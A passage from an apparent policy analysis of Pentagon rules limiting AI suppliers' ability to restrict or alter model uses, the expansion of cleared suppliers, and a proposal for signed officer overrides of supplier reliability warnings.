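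The last of these helps accountability whatever one thinks of the dispute, because investigators cannot reconstruct a strike if the supplier has quietly changed the software since. But the memorandum goes beyond sudden interference by requiring agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Together with the January order, this leaves suppliers little room to set limits, even in advance.

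The Pentagon has also made itself less dependent on any one company. On 1 May it increased the number of suppliers cleared to provide leading AI models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. A company that refuses to allow a particular use of its model can now expect a competitor to allow it.

The Pentagon could keep the final decision and still use what suppliers know. It could require suppliers to put in writing any use for which they consider a model unreliable, and require a named officer to sign before anyone overrules the warning. Contractors already have a reason to disclose known dangers, because under *Boyle v. United Technologies* disclosure helps them defend against later lawsuits. If a model failed in the way its supplier had described, investigators would know which officer to question first.
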